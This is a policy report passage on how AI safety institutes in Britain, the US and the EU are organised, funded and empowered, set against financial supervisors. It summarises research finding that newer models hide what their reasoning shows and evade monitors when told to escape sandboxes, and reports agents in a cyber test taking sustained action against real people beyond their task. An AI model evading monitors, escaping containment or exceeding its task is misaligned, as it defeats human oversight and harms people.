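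Australia has a similar forum for regulators of digital platforms, known as DP-REG. The country's competition authority recommended that the government endorse the forum as permanent, and the forum's members repeated the call in a joint statement. Permanence would protect the forum from a loss of interest, but it wouldn't in itself give the forum the power to make decisions.

### The European Central Bank's case for one supervisor

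The strongest objection to relying on cooperation is that nobody may see the whole problem. Carmassi, Gati and colleagues (2026), writing for the European Central Bank, make this argument in *Integrated supervision as a pillar of European capital markets*. They count 52 national authorities that supervise finance in Europe, arranged in 16 ways. Many fund managers, market operators and crypto firms work across borders, while each national supervisor concentrates on risks at home. The authorities exchange information, but in the bank's view this "cannot fully substitute" for one supervisor that sees how the risks are connected.

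They also argue that dividing responsibility can delay action. Suppose four supervisors must all agree before a firm has to reduce its risks, and each has an 80% chance of deciding within a week. If their delays are independent, the chance that all four decide within the week is about 41% (0.8⁴). In practice, the delays may be linked, because one urgent phone call may speed up all four supervisors, or one reluctant supervisor may hold up the rest for months.

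The European Central Bank has an interest in the outcome, because it is a European institution that already supervises large banks and is likely to favor more European supervision. But the proposal would mainly strengthen a different body, the European Securities and Markets Authority, and would leave smaller, mostly domestic firms with national supervisors.

The count of 52 supervisors is less bad than it sounds, because there are about two for each of the European Union's 27 members. Even if every country merged its own supervisors, 27 would remain. The 52 also largely watch different firms, so most of their checks are not duplicates.

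Supporters of national supervisors can reply that national bodies know local firms and local law better. Carmassi and colleagues themselves acknowledge that insolvency, tax and company law still differ between countries. National supervisors also answer to the parliaments of the countries whose taxpayers may have to pay for a failure. If a single European supervisor misunderstands a new kind of product, it will make the same mistake everywhere, whereas one of 27 national supervisors might notice the danger and warn the others.

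That last advantage depends on the others listening. The bank's article describes how delays could arise but gives no example of a firm that supervisors failed to stop because they were slow to agree. A record of when each authority first noticed a cross-border problem, when it told the others and when someone acted would show whether cooperation was too slow. It would also show whether the delay came from spotting the problem or from deciding who should deal with it.

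## How are AI safety institutes organised now?

Most AI safety institutes can't order a company to do anything, whereas each of Europe's financial supervisors can order a bank to open its books. The British and American institutes need developers' permission to test advanced AI models, but the EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to models. All three are part of larger government bodies. In 2025 and 2026, the British and American governments renamed their institutes and changed the institutes' priorities or place in government. Neither government needed a vote in the legislature to do this.

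### A large British laboratory without powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. No act of Parliament created it, so it has no duties in law. In June 2026 AISI put its funding at £66 million a year, more than nine times the Home Office's upper estimate for the new facial recognition watchdog. It had over 100 technical staff and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing.

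The institute's staff test whether models can help somebody carry out a cyberattack, for example, and how well a developer's safeguards prevent misuse. They also study whether AI systems behave as intended and whether a system could copy itself or evade human control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent ministry until July 2026, reported in its annual accounts that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers (DSIT, 2026). This access lets the institute examine some models before their public release.

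Companies cooperate with the institute voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting good people despite paying less than the private sector, but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee say in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to new models or disclosure of incidents, and that nobody has to act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

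The institute therefore has the specialist knowledge an inspector needs and can report what it finds, but developers decide whether to give it access to their models and whether to fix the problems it reports. A developer that disliked a report could withhold its next model, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful. It still publishes findings that are probably unwelcome to developers.

### Agents that are harder to watch

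In December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which takes its technical evidence from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and developers can't yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended. A common precaution is to use a second AI model to monitor the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes out as it works, or both, and block anything harmful. This works only if misbehaviour leaves signs that the monitor can detect.

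The institute found that those signs are getting fainter. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out any reasoning, and when asked, they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software safely), recent models more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. The institute judged that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. It had warned of this problem in May, and some of the decline came faster than it expected.

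The researchers tracked these changes by testing models before release. An outside academic would struggle to get that access, so the report shows what a government tester can add. But AISI can't make developers act on its advice, whereas IPCO could require MI5 to give its judges more information.

Testing can also do harm. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. Staff had given the agents internet access to provide them with the same tools as a real attacker. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most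 testing.

The National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work, and the institute deserves credit for reporting the incident. But AI safety institutes have no inspector, so the institute did not need an inspector's permission to start again.

### A new name, then a new department

British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter explaining the change, the minister at DSIT emphasised its work with defence scientists and the national security community. He also wanted it to prepare for future risks, including those from AI acting without human direction. The institute still lists societal resilience and AI's influence on people among its research areas, so the change of name narrowed its work less than one might expect.

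The larger change came on 22 July 2026, when the UK government announced that it would break up DSIT. Responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* says the move was made because transforming the civil service with AI is urgent. A new AI Taskforce will drive the government's overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth".

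These reasons have little to do with testing dangerous models. The institute's team moved as a unit, so the change needn't reduce its expertise. But it now shares a department with officials whose job is to get the civil service using AI quickly. That may help the institute get a hearing from the prime minister, but it may also put the institute under pressure when a test produces an inconvenient result.

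This came only eight days after DSIT's annual report described "a more integrated department" that had just absorbed the national broadband agency and the UK Space Agency. The Institute for Government complained that DSIT was starting another reorganisation just after getting through the trauma of the last one, and predicted more uncertainty and a loss of focus. That is a forecast, though the think tank's earlier research on new departments supports it. In December, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT.

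The institute already had a link to the centre of government through Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. She has since become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credits her with building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract investment in AI.

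Like the joint appointment of the biometrics and camera commissioners, this arrangement avoided much coordination. An adviser who understood a worrying test result could take it to the prime minister. But the same adviser also had to consider investment, which a strict response to the result might discourage.

Ministers have also proposed new legal powers. In October 2026 the government announced plans to change legislation and introduce a new system for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). That month it also proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

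The government would hold those powers, and ministers could let the institute use them or give the job to someone else. In November the committee of MPs still listed the lack of statutory access to models as one of ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Another was the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's release.

### Three American names in three years

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 without a dedicated act of Congress. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under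 the guise of national security", according to CDO Magazine. The charge was strange because the institute had no power to regulate anyone, but it showed the new administration's priorities clearly.

In September 2026 Donald Trump said the government would officially rename AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" didn't describe the technology accurately (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). CAISI has accordingly become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a change that had less to do with the institute itself than its previous renaming did. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

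NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's duties. The centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign systems for backdoors and helps industry write voluntary standards. Abroad, it represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

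The office that asks an American developer for permission to test its model also defends that developer against foreign rules. Carrigan linked this mixture of roles to poor performance. A company may share more with an office that is useful to it, which is an argument for combining the roles here. But depending on a company's cooperation and promoting its exports both give the office reason to go easy on it.

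Promoting American AI has become a larger part of CAISI's stated mission. In March 2026, NIST presented five focus areas for CAISI, and the first two were spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI (NIST, 2026). The others were tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing American models for dangerous abilities isn't named, though it could come under secure deployment. NIST also renamed a consortium that it had launched in 2024 with about 200 industry partners to support safe and trustworthy AI. The consortium will now focus on "AI innovation and adoption", The National (2026) reported.

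The institute is also small. In June 2026 NIST (2026) put the institute's budget at $11.0 million and requested $28.0 million for 2027. The British institute gets seven or eight times the current amount. If each employee costs $220,000 a year (an assumed figure), $11 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. The larger budget could make a great difference to testing, but the increase might not go to the testers. NIST said the money was for faster innovation, global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

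Chris Fall became director of CAISI in April 2026 and resigned in July, after which NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was to continue overseeing CAISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Who decides when an American model comes out?

Until 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves when to release a model. On 2 June that year, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it largely as a cyber defence measure. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, where an earlier draft had allowed up to 90. It expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

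Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. It did this under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

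The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now licenses AI models in practice, whatever the order says. The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually critical of Trump, likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only". This seems broadly right. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best models for 19 days has a strong reason to hand over its next model early and wait for a sign of approval before releasing it. The government doesn't need a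 licensing law if companies expect to suffer for releasing models without approval.

However, two episodes in one month may not amount to a settled system, and export controls are a clumsy substitute for a licence. They restrict who may receive a technology but don't set out what a developer must do to make a model safe. Under a normal licensing law, the conditions would also be public and a rejected company could appeal. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same test to every company, or whether they are checking for danger at all.

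CAISI could not have made either decision, because its agreements with developers are voluntary. At most, it could give its test results to the people who did. The order gave instructions to the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, pointed this out in a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, the most advanced ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

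If those reports are right, the institute lost a way to put pressure on developers, which it can't compel to do anything, and outsiders lost a way to judge whether its tests are any good. But the institute's page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released ten days before Budd's letter. Any ban may therefore have covered only American models, or have come after that assessment.

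### The AI Office can insist

The EU put technical work and enforcement in one body, the AI Office. The European Commission set it up in 2024 as part of its digital department, and by 2025 it had more than 125 staff, paid from the Commission's budget. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and the office carries out this work.

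Under the Act, the office can require a developer to produce documents. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties began in August 2025 and these enforcement powers took effect a year later, so there has been little time to see how the office uses them.

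The Act doesn't require developers to submit each model for government testing before release. Britain's AISI, which relies on developers' permission, may therefore see a model earlier than the European office does, despite the office's legal powers.

The AI Office may also take over some supervision from national authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the Office supervise many AI products built by the same company as the underlying model. The Commission said this would reduce fragmentation, which is also the European Central Bank's argument for a single financial supervisor.

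South Korea's institute is part of a state-funded electronics research centre, and a law that took effect in January 2026 provides for such an institute. That makes it harder for a minister to abolish quietly, although the science ministry handles enforcement. Canada's institute commissions some research through CIFAR, a research charity, and some through the National Research Council, a government laboratory. Academics who do the CIFAR work are employed outside government.

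### Six functions and who holds them

| Function | UK: AISI | US: CAISSI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Testing | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement | Yes, and can demand access |
| Standards | Shares methods and tools | Helps write voluntary standards | Helps prepare codes of practice |
| Rule-making | No | No | Drafts rules for the Commission |
| Enforcement | No | No; Commerce controls exports | Yes, for general-purpose models |
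| Promotion of industry | No; its parent promotes AI use | Yes | Yes |

American AI oversight is more concentrated than it looks. NIST, which does the testing, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also imposed the export controls on Anthropic. The tester and the nearest thing to an enforcer therefore answer to the same cabinet secretary, whose department also helps American companies sell abroad.

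Almost no part of the British government is responsible for enforcing AI safety. The Information Commission can act if a model misuses personal data, and Ofcom can act if a service breaks online safety law, but no regulator has the job of stopping a company from releasing a dangerous model.

The European office has duties in every row of the table, and these could conflict. Its staff encourage European companies to build and use AI, help developers agree a code of practice, and may later have to recommend fining one of those developers for breaking the Act.

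## How should AI safety institutes be structured in the light of these cases?

A government can set up an AI safety institute as an independent technical body, or put its testers inside a ministry, a regulator, or a body that writes standards or promotes industry. The earlier cases suggest keeping the testers in one team, away from anyone whose job is to promote AI. Whether they should also be separate from enforcement depends mostly on whether the law gives them access to models.

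### Who wants what

Campaigners for a single agency want testing and enforcement in one place. The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning the British institute into a regulator that can enforce safety standards for the most advanced models. In its American brief, it proposes doing the same with the US institute and moving it out of the Commerce Department. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also proposes an adaptable, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development.

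The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also calls for a new regulator, but because many British regulators deal with some harm from AI and nobody coordinates them, so some people who suffer harm can't get redress. The proposals therefore agree less than the shared term "an AI regulator" suggests, since a regulator that watches a handful of developers needs different staff from one that protects workers from unfair disciplinary software.

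The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and civil society, instead favours strengthening existing regulators and giving them a shared technical institute. Each regulator would watch AI in its own industry, using the technical institute's tools and findings. One obstacle was funding, since the government had given existing regulators £10 million to build skills, compared with £400 million for the technical institute until the end of the decade. Another was that some fields, such as educational technology, have no regulator.

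The same paper also supports a third position, that testing should be kept apart from enforcement. It says the institute shouldn't become a regulator because it would lose its position as a trusted technical body. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (two of them former chief AI officials of the National Security Agency and NIST), goes further. It proposes separating the writing of safety specifications, the building of shared testing tools and the testing itself, and letting AI companies pay only for the tools. The plan's weakness is that it divides a very small number of experts among at least three employers.

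The British government has promised to put its institute on a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. ControlAI cites the promise in support of a regulator, but a law can make an institute permanent without giving it the power to issue orders.

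### Lessons from treaties

The best-known paper on centralising AI governance, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), concerns international bodies. It draws on the history of trade and environmental agreements, and finds that a central body has more political power and lower costs, partly because separate organisations must each hire scarce machine learning experts. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which caused problems for climate treaties because they are potent greenhouse gases. Countries took almost thirty years to agree to amend the ozone treaty.

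However, central bodies are slow to create and can be brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, although fragmentation can benefit powerful parties too, since they can afford to send people to every meeting. Cihon and colleagues concluded that design matters more than the degree of centralisation, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

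Slowness is less of a problem for a national institute than for a treaty, because a parliament can create an agency with a single act and no company has a veto. But a voluntary testing scheme that demands more of developers will probably attract fewer of them, just as a treaty that demands more of its members attracts fewer countries. Both can also be brittle. If the only government team that tests models overlooks a kind of fault, no other official is likely to find it.

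### Independent of whom?

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes judging a body's independence by who can remove its members and who pays them. At the British institute, the government does both. A legally independent institute whose head had a fixed term could more safely publish a result that embarrassed a developer and the minister seeking that developer's investment.

Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute says this made it less effective. The Institute prefers the example of the National Data Guardian, who is legally independent of the health department and issues guidance, while the data protection regulator holds the enforcement powers.

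The Surveillance Camera Commissioner was also independent and relied on guidance, and governments left the post empty for over a year. An AI institute with over a hundred technical staff would be harder to neglect, because developers use its findings to fix their models, but a developer that didn't want to delay a release might welcome its abolition. Even constitutional autonomy did not protect Mexico's transparency institute, which the government abolished by amending the constitution.

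### A desk near the prime minister

Keeping Britain's AI safety institute in a ministry has worked better than one might expect. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, credits its success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent", according to CEPA, a think tank. A ministry could provide all four without waiting for a law.

An institute inside government can also get a warning to the prime minister quickly. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and promised to publish it. An independent agency might have waited weeks for a meeting. However, it was up to the prime minister whether to publish the letter, and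 a different one might have kept it private.

A unit in a ministry also moves whenever ministers reorganise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two political changes to the institute's mandate in its first 15 months, though the second seems mainly to have formalised the first. The equality commission's moves between departments suggest that delays to budgets and hiring may do more harm than changes of mandate.

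Mexico is the most worrying precedent for a watchdog inside the executive, because hardly any appeals against the government now succeed there. But the British institute is only loosely comparable, since it mostly examines private companies, while Mexican officials judge their own colleagues. The two cases would be more alike if the institute had to test AI that its own department had bought for the civil service.

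### Would companies tell a regulator less?

If the testers work inside a regulator, the regulator can act on what they find. IPCO could make MI5 give IPCO's judges more information because it both inspected MI5 and approved its warrants. The usual objection is that developers will show less to an enforcer than to a testing body with no power to penalise them.

Suppose a new model has ten dangerous faults. A voluntary institute gets early access and help from the developer's engineers, finds eight of the faults and persuades the developer to correct six. A regulator gets only what the law requires and finds six, but has all six corrected, so the result is the same. Keeping testing separate from enforcement therefore gets more faults corrected only if combining them would lose more corrections through poorer access than it would gain through enforcement power.

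There is some evidence that voluntary cooperation can work. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all. A regulator could hardly have done better. But a developer could fix these faults and still release the model. Legal powers would matter more when the only safe response is to delay the release for six months, and the GPT-5 case provides no evidence about that situation.

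Banks talk to supervisors that can punish them, although the insurer HIH misled APRA. But a bank needs its supervisor's permission to operate, whereas a Californian developer can delay releasing a model in Britain or never release it there. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) relays a warning that the close relationships with companies that give an institute voluntary access can also make it less willing to enforce rules.

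Another danger is that the testers may end up working on licence applications, because these have deadlines and exploratory tests don't. The FSA's bank supervisors similarly ended up working on conduct paperwork.

### Standards are compatible with testing, promotion is not

A test is useful to other people only if they can repeat it, which is a good reason to put testers in a standards body such as NIST. Testing and setting standards both need careful measurement, so combining them creates a broad mandate in Carrigan's sense, but a fairly harmless one. Promoting the industry, however, conflicts with testing its products. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling and earned revenue from it, shows the danger of conflicting duties. The American institute sells no leases and has no rules to relax, so it can't fail in quite the same way, but it could still choose gentler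 tests or publish less.

Congress may make the American arrangement permanent. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously backed a bill to establish the institute in law as part of NIST, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, less than the $28 million that NIST had requested for 2027. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the institute may hire. The cap could leave the institute short of expertise even if the merger with NIST worked well.

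Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different kind of standards body in July 2026. It would resemble FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator, and the leading AI companies would fund it. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests would later become a condition of release in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies, so a securities regulator might end up overseeing tests for biological weapons risks.

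Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit ratings that issuers of securities paid for before 2008. The Office of Thrift Supervision was also funded by fees, and it gained financially from leniency because some banks could choose another supervisor. If every AI developer had to use the same body and pay a levy, that body would not gain customers by making its tests lenient, though the companies could still lobby its board.

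Britain faces a milder version of the promotion problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British testing firms grow, in an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that widening the institute's mandate would take a political decision, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. They would leave the national accreditation service to certify the firms, which is sensible because the institute would find it awkward to fail a firm it had trained.

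### Scarce experts and 17 days without access

Very few people can test advanced AI well, and private companies employ more and more of them. This favours putting a government's testers in a single body. A country with 150 good testers would get more from one team than from ten sector regulators with 15 each, because a team of 15 can't cover cyberattacks, biology and loss of control in any depth. But scarcity also makes a careless merger more dangerous. APRA could rebuild its insurance expertise over several years, but an AI institute that lost half its testers might miss several generations of models before it recovered.

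Dependence on company consent supports the opposite conclusion, at least for now. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the administration also wanted to be sure the systems were secure before sharing them with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

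The US administration backed down in October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. An institute in this position has good reason not to look like an enforcer, but staying friendly with developers did not protect it from the developers' government. A British right of access might not have protected it either, because the companies would then have faced contradictory demands from two governments.

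What needs testing also changes within months, so it helps to have a single head who can reassign staff in a week and a law that doesn't fix the tests in detail. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of testing these models, so a lone team may be confidently using the wrong test. That makes Landau's argument for a second check unusually strong here.

Independent verification organisations, which would be licensed expert bodies outside government, could supply that check. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that companies could capture them if governments design them badly. Burnham has also endorsed independent verification, with experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Experts embedded in a company will learn a great deal, but they may also start to share its assumptions, which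 would make their checks less independent.

The clearest reason to keep AI safety institutes separate is the pressure to serve industrial policy. South Korea's data protection commission took on the job of widening the use of data when it became independent, and the British and American governments now want AI to deliver growth. An institute that tests AI can give useful technical advice to the officials pursuing growth without working for them.

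### Safeguards and their costs

Ministers may still merge an institute for reasons that have little to do with testing. If they do, they should first list each of its duties and who will take it over. When the government planned to abolish the biometrics and camera offices, researchers found several duties that nobody was due to take over. The British AI institute's work could be even more easily lost, because none of its duties are set out in statute. The list would have to be based on what its staff do, such as maintaining Inspect, a free testing tool that several other national institutes use. A fixed list would soon be out of date, so each entry should expire after perhaps two years unless somebody renews it.

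Safety testing also needs a named head, so that neglect is visible, as it was when Australia's FOI post was empty. But a vacancy can then stop the work, as it stopped biometric casework in England and Wales, so the law should let a deputy act. The head should have no second job in government, unlike the British institute's vice-chair.

A ring-fenced budget would let outsiders see how much money goes to testing, which nobody could see for disability at the equality commission. Ring-fencing can tie up money where it is less needed, but letting the regulator's head move as much as 5% of the money each year, with a published explanation, would deal with most emergencies.

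A legal right of access is harder to obtain but probably more useful. IPCO got the Foreign Office's documents after ten months because it could compel disclosure. Nguyen and colleagues would extend access to systems that companies use internally and haven't released, and would tie it to the companies' funding commitments so that they couldn't quietly withdraw access or funding. Companies may respond by handing over only the legal minimum. The law's reach would also be limited, since the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Britain could penalise a foreign firm that sells there, but has little power over one that releases its model free online.

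The testers should publish their own report. IPCO couldn't make GCHQ account for its missing memory sticks, but it could name the problem in public and return to it. Detailed findings about an AI model might help attackers, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for those with clearance. The head of testing should decide what to leave out, except where genuine secrets are involved. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee of MPs, told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

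Officials also need a baseline from before the merger, which Ofcom's creators neglected to set. An outside team could give the institute some older models with faults that only the team knows about, and record how many the institute finds. Counting tests isn't enough, because a body can run many easy ones. This would take testers away from new models for a few weeks, and the faults of 2026 may be a poor guide to those of 2029.

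The same outside team should repeat the exercise about three years later as part of an independent review. The Home Office reviewed its own law on covert powers, and APRA commissioned an outside review only after HIH had collapsed. Reviewers who understand the subject and have worked for neither the institute nor a developer are hard to find. Other countries' institutes could lend some, though they depend on the same few companies for access.

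### When 200 testers join a regulator of 1,000

In an invented country, an institute with 200 staff and £40 million a year joins a regulator that licenses AI products and has 1,000 staff and £100 million a year. The finance ministry cuts the combined budget by 5%, to £133 million. The table shows how the testing might look three years later.

| | Before | Merged, no safeguards | Merged, with safeguards |
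|---|---|---|---|
| Testing budget | £40 million | £33 million | £38 million |
| Testing staff | 200 | 165 | 190 |
| Experienced testers | 200 | 135 | 180 |
| Major models seen before release, out of 12 a year | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Known faults found, out of 20 | 16 | 11, but nobody measures it | 15 |
| Public reporting | Own reports | Two pages in the regulator's annual report | Own annual report |

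Without safeguards, the regulator's head takes the whole £7 million cut from the £40 million testing budget, because the law sets deadlines for licences but not for tests. A separate institute would have lost £2 million to the same 5% cut, so the merger accounts for the other £5 million. The published accounts show only the regulator's remaining total of £133 million, not how much testing lost. With a ring-fence, ministers can still cut testing to £38 million, but they must defend that figure in public, and the regulator's head can't cut it further.

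About 30 testers leave each year, or 90 over the three years. Without safeguards, the merged body can afford to replace 55 of them, and on the regulator's ordinary pay scale it hires 25 experienced people and 30 generalists. Total staff numbers fall by less than a fifth, but the number of experienced testers falls by about a third. With safeguards, the named head can set pay and replaces 80 leavers, 70 of them with experienced people. But if 100 technical staff on the licensing side each demand another £20,000 to match their colleagues, meeting those demands costs £2 million a year, which has to come out of the licensing budget.

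Some developers also become more guarded, because what they show the testers might soon count against their licence application. Developers show the unprotected unit seven models a year instead of ten. The legal right of access gives testers access to all 12, though a few developers send the files on the last permitted day and answer no questions.

The regulator's annual report looks good whether or not model testing has weakened, because nearly all of the 3,000 "assessments" it records are licence files. Only the testers' own report lists the models they examined, the faults they found and which of those faults developers corrected.

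The timing of the right of access also matters. If parliament merges the two bodies in January and grants the right two years later, the testers will see seven models a year in the meantime and miss six that the old institute would have tested.
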